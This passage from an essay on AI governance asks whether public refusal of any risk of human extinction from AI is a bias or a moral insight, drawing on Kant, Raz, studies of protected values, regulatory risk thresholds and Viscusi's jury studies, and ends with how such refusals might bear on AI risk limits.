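The result depends on how much safety the wait provides. In *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, an online post that adds pauses to Jones's model, a six-month delay reduces the yearly risk by only 5% or 10% (from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%). The pause increases the value of the future by as much as 3.27% in some cases, but in most cases the lost growth slightly outweighs the added safety. The pause is worthwhile only if the benefit of extra wealth shrinks fairly slowly as people get richer, and either the future is given more weight or the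 pause achieves the larger reduction. If that benefit shrinks quickly, the planner would run the AI only briefly, so a pause would remove less risk.

### Refusing at 1% and at 1 in a billion

Someone who refuses a 1% risk of extinction may be weighing costs and benefits consistently. They may think a safe version is a year or two away, or care about people who will live long after them.

The second reason has a large effect. In the formula where utility can't exceed 7, ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people close to that ceiling anyway, so infinite wealth tomorrow only gets them there sooner. On the slower path, they would miss a total of 50 units of utility, or about seven years of life at the ceiling. A person who counts every future year equally should therefore refuse a 1% risk of human extinction if they expect humanity to last more than about 700 years, and a 1 in 1,000 risk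 if they expect it to last more than about 7,000.

Refusal is harder to justify when the benefit is cures. Halving a death rate of 1% would save about 40 million people a year in a world of eight billion. A 1% extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, as many as the cures would prevent in two years. Someone who counts only those people should refuse the 1% risk if they could have the cures safely within two years, and otherwise accept it. At the 1 in 1,000 risk this account began with, they should refuse only if the wait for safe cures were shorter than about ten weeks. Counting future generations doesn't necessarily favour refusal, because they would benefit from the cures too. When Jones gives the future much more weight, his planner accepts risks of up to about 90% for a technology that halves the death rate, partly because he assumes that longer lives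 mean a larger population.

When the risk of extinction is 1 in a billion, a refusal is very hard to explain as the result of weighing risks against benefits. Someone who weighed them would turn down infinite wealth at those odds only if they expected humanity to last about seven billion years, which is probably longer than the Sun will last. For the cures, the risk amounts to eight expected deaths, and they would prevent that many deaths from disease in about six seconds.

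A person might still refuse because they don't believe the figure. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts have made a serious mistake and the real risk is 1 in 100. Their estimate of the risk should then be at least 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the experts' figure. Such doubts are reasonable for a technology that nobody has built before, so a refusal that looks absolute may be an ordinary judgment about evidence.

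If the person accepts the figure and still refuses, the bias argument works against them only if they claim to be comparing gains and losses, or to value survival infinitely. It doesn't refute someone who follows a rule against knowingly creating a risk of extinction, but that person has to defend the rule even when following it means that 40 million people a year die of diseases the technology would have cured.

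## Do the refusals reflect a moral insight?

Someone who turns down cures that would save 40 million people a year because of a 1 in a billion risk of extinction needs a good reason. Four reasons are worth considering. Human life may have no price, or the gamble may wrong people who never agreed to it. A firm rule may lead to better decisions than judging each offer separately. And public outrage may protect a value that everyone depends on. A person can accept any one of these reasons without the others, and not all of them justify refusing no matter how small the risk is.

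### Things without a price

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), holds that things have either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can take its place as an equivalent. Skill at work has a market price, and wit has what Kant calls an affective price, because people enjoy it without needing it. Whatever has a dignity "admits of no equivalent", and Kant thinks this is true only of morality and of humanity, so far as it is capable of morality. A defence of the refusals could run as follows:

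1. Every person has a dignity, which no amount of any other good can equal.
2. Anyone who accepts a benefit as payment for people's lives treats the two as equivalents.
3. So nobody may accept any benefit as payment for people's lives.

Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to reason and to set oneself goals, not the human species. His argument therefore supports protecting the eight billion people now alive more directly than it supports ensuring that the species continues after them.

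Dignity is not an infinitely large value either. Kant writes that we should think of a person as an end "only negatively", as something never to act against. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that it is better to speak of humanity's status than of its value. A citizen's right to a fair trial is a status in this sense, since a government has to respect it but has no duty to hold as many fair trials as possible. A Kantian can therefore refuse the gamble without having to say that the world should spend its whole income on preventing extinction.

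Joseph Raz reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, illustrates it with a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. A real friend would refuse and be indignant, and Raz thinks these reactions are part of what friendship is. They also express a high regard for the friendship, which he argues makes sense only if the friend believes that friendship and money can't be compared. He rules out the beliefs that the money is better and that the two are equally good. He also rules out the belief that the friendship is better, because a friend who held it should be glad to buy a friendship for money, and friends don't want to do that either.

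Chang objects that a friend can surely think friendship is worth more than a dollar. She also imagines someone who considers the question for the first time and decides that friendship and money are comparable. It would be very odd to conclude that none of this person's friendships were real. Being willing to sell a friend for a dollar might show that, but believing that the two are comparable doesn't. Her objection seems right, but it doesn't count against refusing to sell, since a person can refuse to sell something because they think it is much better than money.

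Raz's idea has further problems as a defence of "no at any odds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where either seems reasonable. People who refuse to risk extinction don't think it would be just as reasonable to accept the risk. Their view is closer to what the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping, in which any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another.

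Raz also says that people who care more about money than about friends are not mistaken, as long as they realise that they are incapable of friendship. If survival worked the same way, refusers would be right about their own commitments but would have no grounds for calling anyone else wrong. This would not help them much, because anyone who gambles with human survival also risks the refusers' lives.

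The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that different things should be valued in different ways. We use tools, admire paintings, respect strangers and love our children, and it is a mistake to treat a child like a tool. On this view, it is already a mistake to ask what sum would make up for everybody's death. Chang replies that Anderson misunderstands what it means for two goods to be comparable. A parent can judge that a child matters more than a car without treating the child as something to sell. Anderson's defenders could accept this and still hold that selling a life expresses contempt for it.

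### From a sale to a small risk

These examples all concern giving something up for certain, whereas the gamble carries only a small chance of loss. Kant doesn't settle whether the argument also applies to risks. He mentions people who risk their lives to preserve them, but leaves such cases for another work.

Raz's discussion suggests that any moral insight behind these refusals applies only partly to AI risk. Chang reports that many people would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen but would accept a higher wage for a job with the same exposure. Most would not take cash to let someone die, yet they would limit what they spend to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Raz thinks a direct sale symbolises a lack of respect, while an indirect trade need not, because people have to balance work, health and friendship in their lives. An AI project that aims to cure diseases but carries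 a risk as a side effect looks more like the dangerous job than like a sale. But the AI developer risks everyone else's life, rather than balancing goods within a single life as the worker does.

A legal example supports the same conclusion. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* cites the legal writer Starkie, who held in 1824 that a court must never deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people it could convict by doing so. Every court system convicts some innocent people by mistake, yet hardly anyone concludes that trials should be abolished. So an absolute ban on doing something deliberately is compatible with accepting some risk of doing it by accident. But trials protect people from crime. Risking extinction for prosperity is more like a government accepting more wrongful convictions to save money on lawyers, which many people would object to.

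Some philosophers who want to keep absolute priorities have therefore tried to allow small risks. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, propose a category of "morally insignificant risk", which lets a Kantian accept material benefits that carry some risk to dignity. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can guide people in risky situations if they ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Without such an exemption, a Kantian could not drive to the shops for ice cream, because any car journey might kill a pedestrian. But with the exemption, a refusal to accept a risk at any odds becomes a refusal to accept risks above a very low limit.

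It is also hard to say which risks are small enough to ignore. Suppose a person ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000, and an AI system could cause extinction in a thousand separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Each risk falls below the threshold, but together they come to about 1 in 1,000.

Smith suggests that we should ignore risks because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. Any particular ticket in a fair lottery is very unlikely to win, but nothing abnormal has happened if it does. Smith doesn't discuss human extinction, but his distinction could help refusers explain why they object to a recognised 1 in a billion risk from AI but not to the unknown risk that a school's pupil will one day design a terrible weapon. If the risk from AI works like a lottery, extinction would be unlucky but not abnormal, so even a tiny risk would count. It would be extremely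 abnormal for a pupil to end the world, so we could ignore that risk and open the school.

This is the best answer I know of in the literature above to that difficulty, but it has a cost.

Nobody has built this technology yet, so there is no normal behaviour to compare it with. A person who wants to stay alive also has no obvious reason to fear an unlucky death more than an abnormal one that is a thousand times as likely.

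### Gambling with other people's lives

Raz's worker accepts the danger personally, but the staff of an AI company would be accepting it for eight billion people. Many people would object to that even if they accepted the odds. They would argue that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their agreement, for a benefit those people may never receive. Someone in a village without a clinic would die with everyone else if the gamble failed, but might never see the cures if it succeeded.

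Kant's discussion of false promises offers some support. A borrower who promises to repay a loan, knowing he won't, uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not share the purpose of the deception. People who think the gamble is wrong can't share its purpose either. But the comparison is imperfect. The borrower needs the lender's money, while an AI company doesn't need the public to be in danger, so it puts people at risk without using them. A better fit is the principle, which Smith attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that nobody may infringe an individual's rights to benefit society in general.

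One objection is that requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid far too much. Drivers, airlines and power stations all put strangers at risk without asking them. If everyone had a veto, a single objector could stop all traffic, or block cures for millions of patients who want them and haven't agreed to go without them.

Defenders can reply that drivers impose similar risks on one another, that nearly everyone benefits from roads, and that voters can change the traffic laws. None of this is true of a company acting alone. On this view, a fair procedure can replace each person's agreement, although people may disagree about which procedure is fair. Fiske and Tetlock point out that a group can decide by consensus, by following its leaders, by majority vote or by comparing costs and benefits, and that none of these methods includes a rule for when to use it.

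The table shows how far the objection reaches. It assumes that the odds and the benefits are the same in every case.

| Who accepts the gamble | Someone who objects only to the lack of consent | Someone who protects human survival |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Refuses | Refuses |
| A government, after a majority vote | May accept, if a vote is enough | Refuses |
| Everyone else in the world | Accepts | Refuses |

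In the last row, the only agreement still missing is the respondent's own. "I haven't consented" is a good reason for other people not to impose the gamble, but it can't be the respondent's reason for withholding consent, because that would be circular. The lack of consent therefore explains why people might refuse a company's offer, but not why anyone would refuse a gamble that all the others had agreed to. (Children and later generations could not agree, so some objection might remain, though parents accept small risks on their children's behalf every day.)

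Consent may also affect how people answer surveys. A person asked "Would you accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction?" may say no because they don't think they have the right to decide for everyone. Researchers could test this by telling respondents that everyone else has agreed and seeing whether their answers change.

### A rule for people who can't trust the numbers

Someone can believe that a sufficiently small risk would be worth taking and still refuse every offer, because they doubt that people can tell which risks are small. The estimates will often come from companies that want to take the risk. Experience can't correct these estimates, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

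Small concessions may also lead to larger ones, because "very little risk" is a less obvious place to stop than "no risk." A government that accepts a risk of 1 in a million this year and doubles its limit every year will accept about 1 in 1,000 ten years from now, though no single increase will have looked dramatic.

Kant thought that people who break a moral law usually still want it to apply to everyone, but allow themselves a few exceptions that seem "insignificant and forced upon us". A company makes both excuses when it calls its risk tiny and says that competition leaves it no choice.

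Some writers defend refusals in other areas on similar grounds. Lim and Baron mention Schwartz's view that nobody should compromise academic standards for anything else. If a university raised one student's grade for a donation, the direct harm might be slight, but other donors would soon ask for the same.

A firm rule of refusal can protect a society when risk estimates are wrong. Suppose a society receives a hundred offers, each with a stated extinction risk of 1 in a million. The figure is right for ninety of them, but the real risk of each of the other ten is 1 in 100. If the society believed the figures and accepted every offer, it would expect a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, but the real total would be about 9.6%. If it refused all hundred, it would avoid this risk but lose the benefits of the ninety offers that were as safe as stated.

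Someone who weighed risks and benefits carefully could do better than either. If they knew that a tenth of the figures were wrong by this much, they would assume every offer carried a risk of about 1 in 1,000 and accept only those whose benefits justified it. But they would need to know how often such figures are wrong, and there are no past human extinctions to learn from. They would also have to stick to the corrected figure when a persuasive company claimed to be an exception. A ban is easier to keep, and outsiders can more easily see when someone has broken it.

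The case for a ban is weaker when refusing is dangerous too. If an AI system would prevent a pandemic that might wipe out humanity, a mistake in either direction could be irreversible.

Even where the ban works well, its justification is practical. A recovering alcoholic turns down a single glass of wine because it is likely to lead to more, not because they think one glass is infinitely bad. Someone who refuses every gamble because they distrust the estimates should accept a good enough offer if they could trust the estimates. This person would treat human survival as tradeable in principle, so they would not hold a protected value, although they might give the same answer of "never" on a questionnaire as someone who does. Few people seem to think of their refusals this way, since Baron and Leshner's respondents seldom chose the reply that a strict rule works better.

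### Guarding a shared value

Tetlock thinks ordinary people defend sacred values against anyone who would treat them as open to trade. If he is right, anger at an offer may be useful even when the offer itself would do no harm.

Fiske and Tetlock explain why a value might need protection. They think a society's agreement about what people may trade is mostly unspoken, incomplete and always changing. They also argue that a breach in one relationship can affect many others. If companies could discuss a price for human survival without anyone objecting, people might start to think of survival as one more item in a budget. Outrage discourages such discussions and so helps to protect the value.

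People can defend a bad value with as much outrage as a good one. People have defended bans on marriage between races with the same anger, and they too believed they were protecting something sacred. To justify the outrage, one has to show separately that the value deserves protection. This is fairly easy for human survival, since almost everyone has a stake in it. But it shows only that people should take survival very seriously, and someone who would accept a 1 in a billion risk to it may already do that.

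Outrage can also fail to protect the value it is meant to guard. Fiske and Tetlock warn that explaining a tradeoff honestly is probably the least effective way for a policymaker to avoid blame. A company that publishes an estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk to human survival may therefore face more anger than one that takes the same risk and publishes nothing. The public would think that nobody was trading away human survival, while companies kept doing so in private.

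There is little direct evidence that values erode without outrage. Tetlock's experiments on moral cleansing did not test whether a threatened value would have weakened if people had done nothing. It would be useful to know whether people who watch others calmly discuss an acceptable risk of extinction become more willing to accept one themselves.

### What would count as evidence of insight?

Even if there is a good argument for refusing, people may refuse for other reasons. Someone may reject the gamble out of disgust and only later learn of a Kantian argument against it. Four kinds of evidence could help distinguish a moral insight from a bias, though none is decisive.

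One test of whether the refusals reflect a moral insight is whether they survive reflection. People often correct their mistakes when they think harder, as when they check a sum. The findings are mixed. Baron and Leshner's respondents kept most of the protected answers they reconsidered, but people in Bartels's study stopped caring whether an official had caused a harm or allowed it once they compared two decisions. People might also keep their answers out of stubbornness. A better test would be to give people the strongest arguments on both sides and ask them again a month later.

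If the refusals reflect a moral insight, they should also depend only on what matters morally. In the wheat questionnaire, people with protected values became less willing to approve as the harm became more likely, which counts in their favour. But in Baron and Leshner's final experiment, they were half as likely to allow the harm if they had stated their values first, and the order of questions has no moral importance. This order effect is a reason to distrust the acceptances as much as the refusals. Other features are harder to use as a test because people disagree about whether they matter. For example, Baron would call it a bias to care who causes a death, but a Kantian would say that this matters morally and that ignoring it is a bias.

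Agreement between cultures is some evidence of insight, because people who grew up with different customs are less likely to share the same local prejudice. In Lim and Baron's study of students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, the countries differed a good deal on banning offensive art, but nearly the same share in each said that destroying forests should never be allowed when this wipes out species (68%, 66% and 67%). The shares were almost as close for exporting toxic waste to poorer countries (80%, 82% and 78%). Opinion varied more within countries than between them, since about a third of the students in each did not rule out destroying forests and about a fifth did not rule out exporting waste. The countries might also be similar on human survival, because extinction, like these actions, would do serious harm to others. However, the students were all at university and answered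 in English, and people everywhere can share a bias, as they do with many optical illusions.

People may refuse for reasons unrelated to whether refusing is right. If so, they could be right only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Most of the differences between the three countries Lim and Baron studied matched local traditions or government policy, which suggests that people often protect what their society has taught them to protect. Lim and Baron also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought people avoid tradeoffs because they want to believe that all good things go together. If that is why someone refuses the cures, the refusal reflects their need for a tidy picture of the world and is not evidence about the gamble.

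Learning a value from one's society doesn't always discredit it. On Raz's account, social conventions help make friendship what it is, so someone who learned from other people that friends are not for sale has learned something true. This argument doesn't work for human survival, because extinction would kill everyone whatever their conventions were.

Refusers can say instead that they are horrified because of that fact. This is plausible at a risk of 1 in 10, where the danger is enormous. At 1 in a billion, the danger is a hundred million times smaller, but the thought of everyone dying is just as horrifying. If the horror alone produces the refusal, the refusal no longer depends on the size of the danger, and the person needs one of the other reasons to keep refusing.

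## What weight should public refusal have in setting AI risk thresholds?

Regulators who have to limit the risk from AI can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether the refusals are a bias or an insight. The limit will apply to people who would take the gamble as well as people who never would. Whether a refusal is right is also a separate question from how much weight it should have. People with mistaken opinions still get to vote, and being right about a moral question doesn't entitle someone to decide it for everyone else.

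A risk threshold is a level of risk above which an activity is prohibited or requires further safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the thresholds that regulators use in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other dangerous industries. The review was not systematic, but it found three main ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### How regulators set a limit

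Some regulators infer what risks people would accept from what they already do. If people accept a certain chance of dying for the convenience of driving, these regulators assume they would accept a similar chance elsewhere. Economists call this revealed preference.

Others compare industries, as American nuclear regulators did with nuclear power and coal. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, which may be why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk, a 1 in a million chance of death per year.

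A few regulators have tried cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators estimated aviation's benefit, measured by company revenue, for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries.

Regulators disagree far more about accidents that kill many people at once. Under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident with 1,000 deaths is unacceptable, and 1 in a million is acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, both 100,000 times stricter.

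### Where refusal breaks each method

Revealed preference fails to measure how people weigh the risk of human extinction. A person who would never accept that risk may still drive to work every day, but this shows only how they weigh a small danger to themselves and a few others. Nobody has ever bought or sold anything that openly carried a stated chance of killing everyone. People do pay for AI products, but one subscription barely changes the risk, so it reveals little beyond what the customer thinks of the product.

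Comparing AI with another industry works only if their accidents are similar. Survivors can investigate a chemical spill, compensate the victims and close the plant, but nobody could do that after extinction. A regulator could still try to extend the existing limits to eight billion deaths, as the table does, although Koessler and colleagues do not. The British and Swiss rows start from the acceptable level for 1,000 deaths and lower it in proportion to the number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

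| Existing limit | Highest yearly risk of extinction it would allow |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million for each individual | 1 in a million |
| British limit for 1,000 deaths | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Swiss limit for 1,000 deaths | 1 in 800 quadrillion |
| Dutch nuclear limit | 1 in 64 sextillion |

The individual limit is so much looser because it doesn't depend on how many people would die together. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in a million, each person's yearly chance of dying from it is also 1 in a million, which meets the limit. But that is 8,000 expected deaths a year, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over a century.

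No one could show that an AI system met any of the other three limits. A regulator who applied them would have to refuse every system with a recognised chance of causing extinction, just as someone who says "no at any odds" would. So the refusers' position is closer to ordinary safety practice than it first appears. But the same limits would probably rule out many virus laboratories too, and regulators did not write them with extinction in mind.

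Cost-benefit analysis fails most directly, because it needs a price for the loss and a refuser won't give one.

A limit can also resemble a refusal once it is in force. Koessler and colleagues note that guidance for regulators often rules out considering benefits when a risk exceeds the unacceptable level. They think this applies only when regulators use a limit, and that regulators should always consider benefits when they define one. A regulator could therefore weigh gains and losses once, in public, and then reject every proposal above the limit, whatever its benefits.

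### Adding up a thousand answers

Suppose 990 people out of 1,000 would each accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction for $10,000, and the other ten would refuse any sum. The 990 are pricing extinction much like any other danger to their own lives. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains how American transport regulators arrived at a value of $9.1 million per life. If workers get an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 workers together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. By the same method, $10,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk comes to $10 million per life.

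The total compensation that the 1,000 people require has no finite value because ten of them would not accept any amount. The median is $10,000, and other ways of combining the answers give other results.

| Rule | Compensation per person | Moral implication |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | Infinite | One person can block the risk for everyone |
| Median | $10,000 | The majority's price binds the minority |
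| Average without the refusers | $10,000 | A refusal is not a valid answer |
| Average with refusals counted as $10 million | $109,900 | A refusal counts heavily, but someone else sets its price |

The argument for using the total or the average is that if a project can compensate everyone it harms, it leaves nobody worse off. No payment could compensate the ten refusers, so anyone who thinks it is wrong to impose a loss that money can't make up for has a reason to accept the infinite result.

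The median works like a majority vote, so it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone objects. A person who would never accept the risk has no more influence on it than a person who wants $10,001. If there were 499 refusers instead of ten, the median would still be $10,000, but with 500 it would have no finite value.

Leaving out the refusers gives the same figure for a different reason. Excluding them is reasonable if they misunderstood the question or were protesting about something else. But if they meant what they said, excluding them removes the strongest objections from the sample, and the result understates how strongly the public objects.

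Capping the refusers' answers keeps them in the average but makes the result depend on whoever chooses the cap. At $10 million, the ten refusers account for 91% of the total. A cap of $1 million would lower the average to $19,900, and a cap of $1 billion would raise it to about $10 million.

Researchers could avoid infinite answers by asking how much each person would pay to prevent the risk, since nobody can pay more than they have. But this assumes that developers are entitled to create the risk and that everyone else has to pay them for safety. It would also give rich refusers more influence than poor ones.

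Better questions would reduce the number of refusers but probably not to zero. People gave up 17% of their protected values when Poliquin offered them specific trades to accept or reject, but only 3% when he asked them to name an acceptable amount, with "never acceptable" as an option. If 17% of the ten refusers changed their minds, about eight would be left, and the average would still be infinite.

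### Five uses of a refusal

A regulator could treat public refusal as a veto, a constraint on developers, a reason for a very low limit, a demand for consent and oversight, or an attitude to discount. The table applies each of these options to two AI systems. The first would provide cures but carry a 1 in a billion risk of extinction. The second would carry some extinction risk but prevent a larger one from pandemics.

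| Use of the refusal | Cures at 1 in a billion | AI that lowers the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Forbidden | Forbidden if anyone objects |
| Constraint on developers | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the rule makes an exception |
| Very low limit | Allowed if the limit is higher than this | Allowed if the limit applies to the total risk |
| Consent and oversight | Up to the public | Up to the public |
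| Discounting | Allowed | Allowed |

A veto would let any person whose life is at stake block the risk. The idea is appealing because some rights don't depend on what a majority wants. A thousand patients can't vote to take a healthy person's kidney, so perhaps eight billion people can't vote to risk the life of someone who objects. But if 1% of humanity refused, those 80 million people would decide the matter regardless of what everyone else wanted. Vetoes can also conflict, since one person might refuse the risk from AI while a patient refuses to die of a disease that AI could have cured.

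A constraint on developers forbids them to create an extinction risk, whatever the benefits. This seems closest to what many refusers believe, if Baron and Spranca are right that protected values are rules about action. The main objection is that if a careful company doesn't build a risky system, a less careful one may, leaving everyone in more danger. Developers can abuse this argument, and Koessler and colleagues worry about companies behaving recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A government can remove that excuse by binding every company in its territory, but it can't bind companies abroad.

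A regulator could instead take the refusals as evidence that people consider extinction much worse than an ordinary accident, and set a limit far below what cost-benefit analysis suggests. Such a limit would still allow useful systems that are very safe, and it fits Koessler and colleagues' view that the margin of safety should be larger when a harm is irreversible. But it would be hard to check whether a system meets the limit. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a yearly risk is below 1 in a million would take about three million years without a disaster. Regulators would have to rely on models and expert judgment, and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

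Many people who refuse the trade-off may object mainly to a company choosing for them. Public consent and oversight would answer that objection, and neither requires the public to agree on a maximum acceptable risk. Regulators in other fields sometimes accept a risk only if the people affected consent, and some consult the public before setting a limit. But a vote in the United States would include only about 4% of the people at risk, and future generations can't vote. A majority might also approve a 10% risk in return for cures, which would leave refusers no safer than if a company had accepted the same risk.

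Discounting the refusals makes sense if they are mistakes, since respecting them could lead to millions of deaths a year that AI would have prevented. But officials would have to separate people who refuse at any odds from people who distrust the figures or would accept only a low risk, and they can't do that with existing polls. Even if they could, governments don't usually ignore votes that rest on poor reasoning.

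The low limit and the demand for oversight are the easiest to defend, and they work better together. With oversight, someone other than the developer checks the estimate, and a limit prevents a majority from approving whatever it likes. Public refusal would then have considerable influence without always deciding the outcome. People who think it is wrong to create any risk of extinction would still object, and only a complete ban could satisfy them.

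### Should the public decide?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small group should not choose which risks humanity takes. They criticise the academic study of existential risk, which they think depends too heavily on the values of a few wealthy and unrepresentative people. They propose that researchers put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a larger group of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk.

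They give three reasons. First, the future of humanity is a shared project, so excluding anyone's views needs a compelling justification. Second, they argue that diverse groups make better judgments, citing work by Hong and Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperformed less diverse groups whose members were individually more accurate. Third, they think democracy works as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them.

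Evidence for the fail-safe includes findings that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But politicians know that the survivors of a famine can vote them out. No election would follow human extinction, so politicians lack that incentive to prevent it. Voters would have to act on a warning, which is harder than reacting to a disaster.

A common objection to such proposals is that majorities misjudge small probabilities. Viscusi describes studies in which consumers would pay a huge premium to reduce the risk from a household cleaner or a pesticide from 5 in 10,000 to zero, but far less for much larger reductions that left some risk. If most people make the same error, adding more people won't cancel it out, so the argument from diversity doesn't help here. Cremer and Kemp mention the complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified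 organisms. They reply that the public isn't indifferent to global catastrophes, which is true but doesn't address whether people are too cautious.

The reply is weaker for AI, because some experts don't think the probability is small. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. People don't need to understand tiny probabilities to judge odds this high sensibly.

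Experts could also estimate the risk while the public decides how much to accept. People would still need to understand the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, but a citizens' assembly, unlike a telephone poll, has time to teach this. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policy changes, and that people often become more concerned and more willing to act when they deliberate. An assembly on AI risk could ask members for their personal limit at the start and again at the end, to see whether refusals persist after several days of argument.

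### Why an institution might avoid naming a number

A regulator or company that sets a limit above zero on the risk of human extinction has to decide whether to publish it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 implies 800,000 expected deaths, and critics would certainly say so. Viscusi's experiments with mock juries give some idea of how people might react.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $4 million per life, but chose not to. Respondents said whether they would award punitive damages, and how much. Some read that the company had done no risk analysis, while others read that it had compared the cost with a value for the lives at stake. In a follow-up, 206 people read either that the analysis had played no part in the decision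 or that similar analyses had made the company's cars safer.

| What the company did | Wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Did an analysis but never used it | 89% | $3 million |
| Did an analysis, and explained its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

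Government safety regulators used the $3 million figure at the time. By that standard, the change to the car was not worth its cost, yet the company that applied it faced the largest award. Viscusi suggests that respondents took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

That can't easily explain the difference between $1 million and $3.5 million, because every group read that the courts had awarded the families $800,000 in compensation. The company that used this figure in its analysis seems to have fared worse because it was pricing lives. But the company without an analysis also thought the risk was not significant, while the other had counted the expected deaths and gone ahead, so people may have been punishing it for knowing the risk. The summary published in 2000 reports that risk analyses made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 article reports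 a change only in their size.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people were severely burned in a car fire. A company memo had valued the benefit of preventing such fires at about $2.40 per car, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that a proper value for each life would have raised the benefit to $77, enough to favour the safer design. But at least one juror objected to the calculation itself, telling reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

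Viscusi thinks cases like this taught car companies to stop analysing such risks. When General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, a 315-page report it had commissioned mentioned no safety studies, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits his explanation, though careless management would also account for it.

An AI company has a similar reason to avoid stating an acceptable risk of extinction. It can instead define its limits by what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A capability threshold like this implies that some level of risk is acceptable but leaves that level unspecified. Capabilities are also much easier to measure than risks, which is a good reason to use such a threshold, so the choice doesn't prove that a company is hiding anything.

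Publishing a risk estimate can draw criticism even without a stated limit. Axios reported that when Hubinger published his figure in September 2026, many people called it a communications gaffe or a marketing trick.

Regulators can still publish a limit, however. British nuclear regulators openly treat a yearly chance of death of up to 1 in a million for a member of the public as "broadly acceptable". They don't profit from the power stations, and their limit concerns one person's death rather than human extinction. Viscusi's follow-up also suggests that a good explanation reduces the anger. A public body could therefore probably publish a limit for AI with less outrage than a company would face. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the limits for other reasons, namely their greater legitimacy and better incentives.

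### What current AI rules require

In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. Their policies may have changed since then.

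The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, judging whether their models meet them, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. None of the chapter's ten commitments sets a numerical limit on extinction risk or any other risk.

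Each company therefore chooses its own limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have to divide risk into measurable levels based on what their models can do, and fix these levels in advance. A company therefore can't decide just before a launch to accept more risk than it used to. But two companies could follow the code and set very different limits, and someone who finds both unacceptable has no say in setting them.

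Public attitudes have a small place in the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, includes a statement that companies recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society" in understanding what their models do, but this concerns a model's effects, not whether its risks are acceptable. Companies must also justify their criteria and describe whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to proceed. A company could presumably answer that it doesn't. It could also use that part of its framework to commit to consulting a citizens' assembly, but the code doesn't require this.
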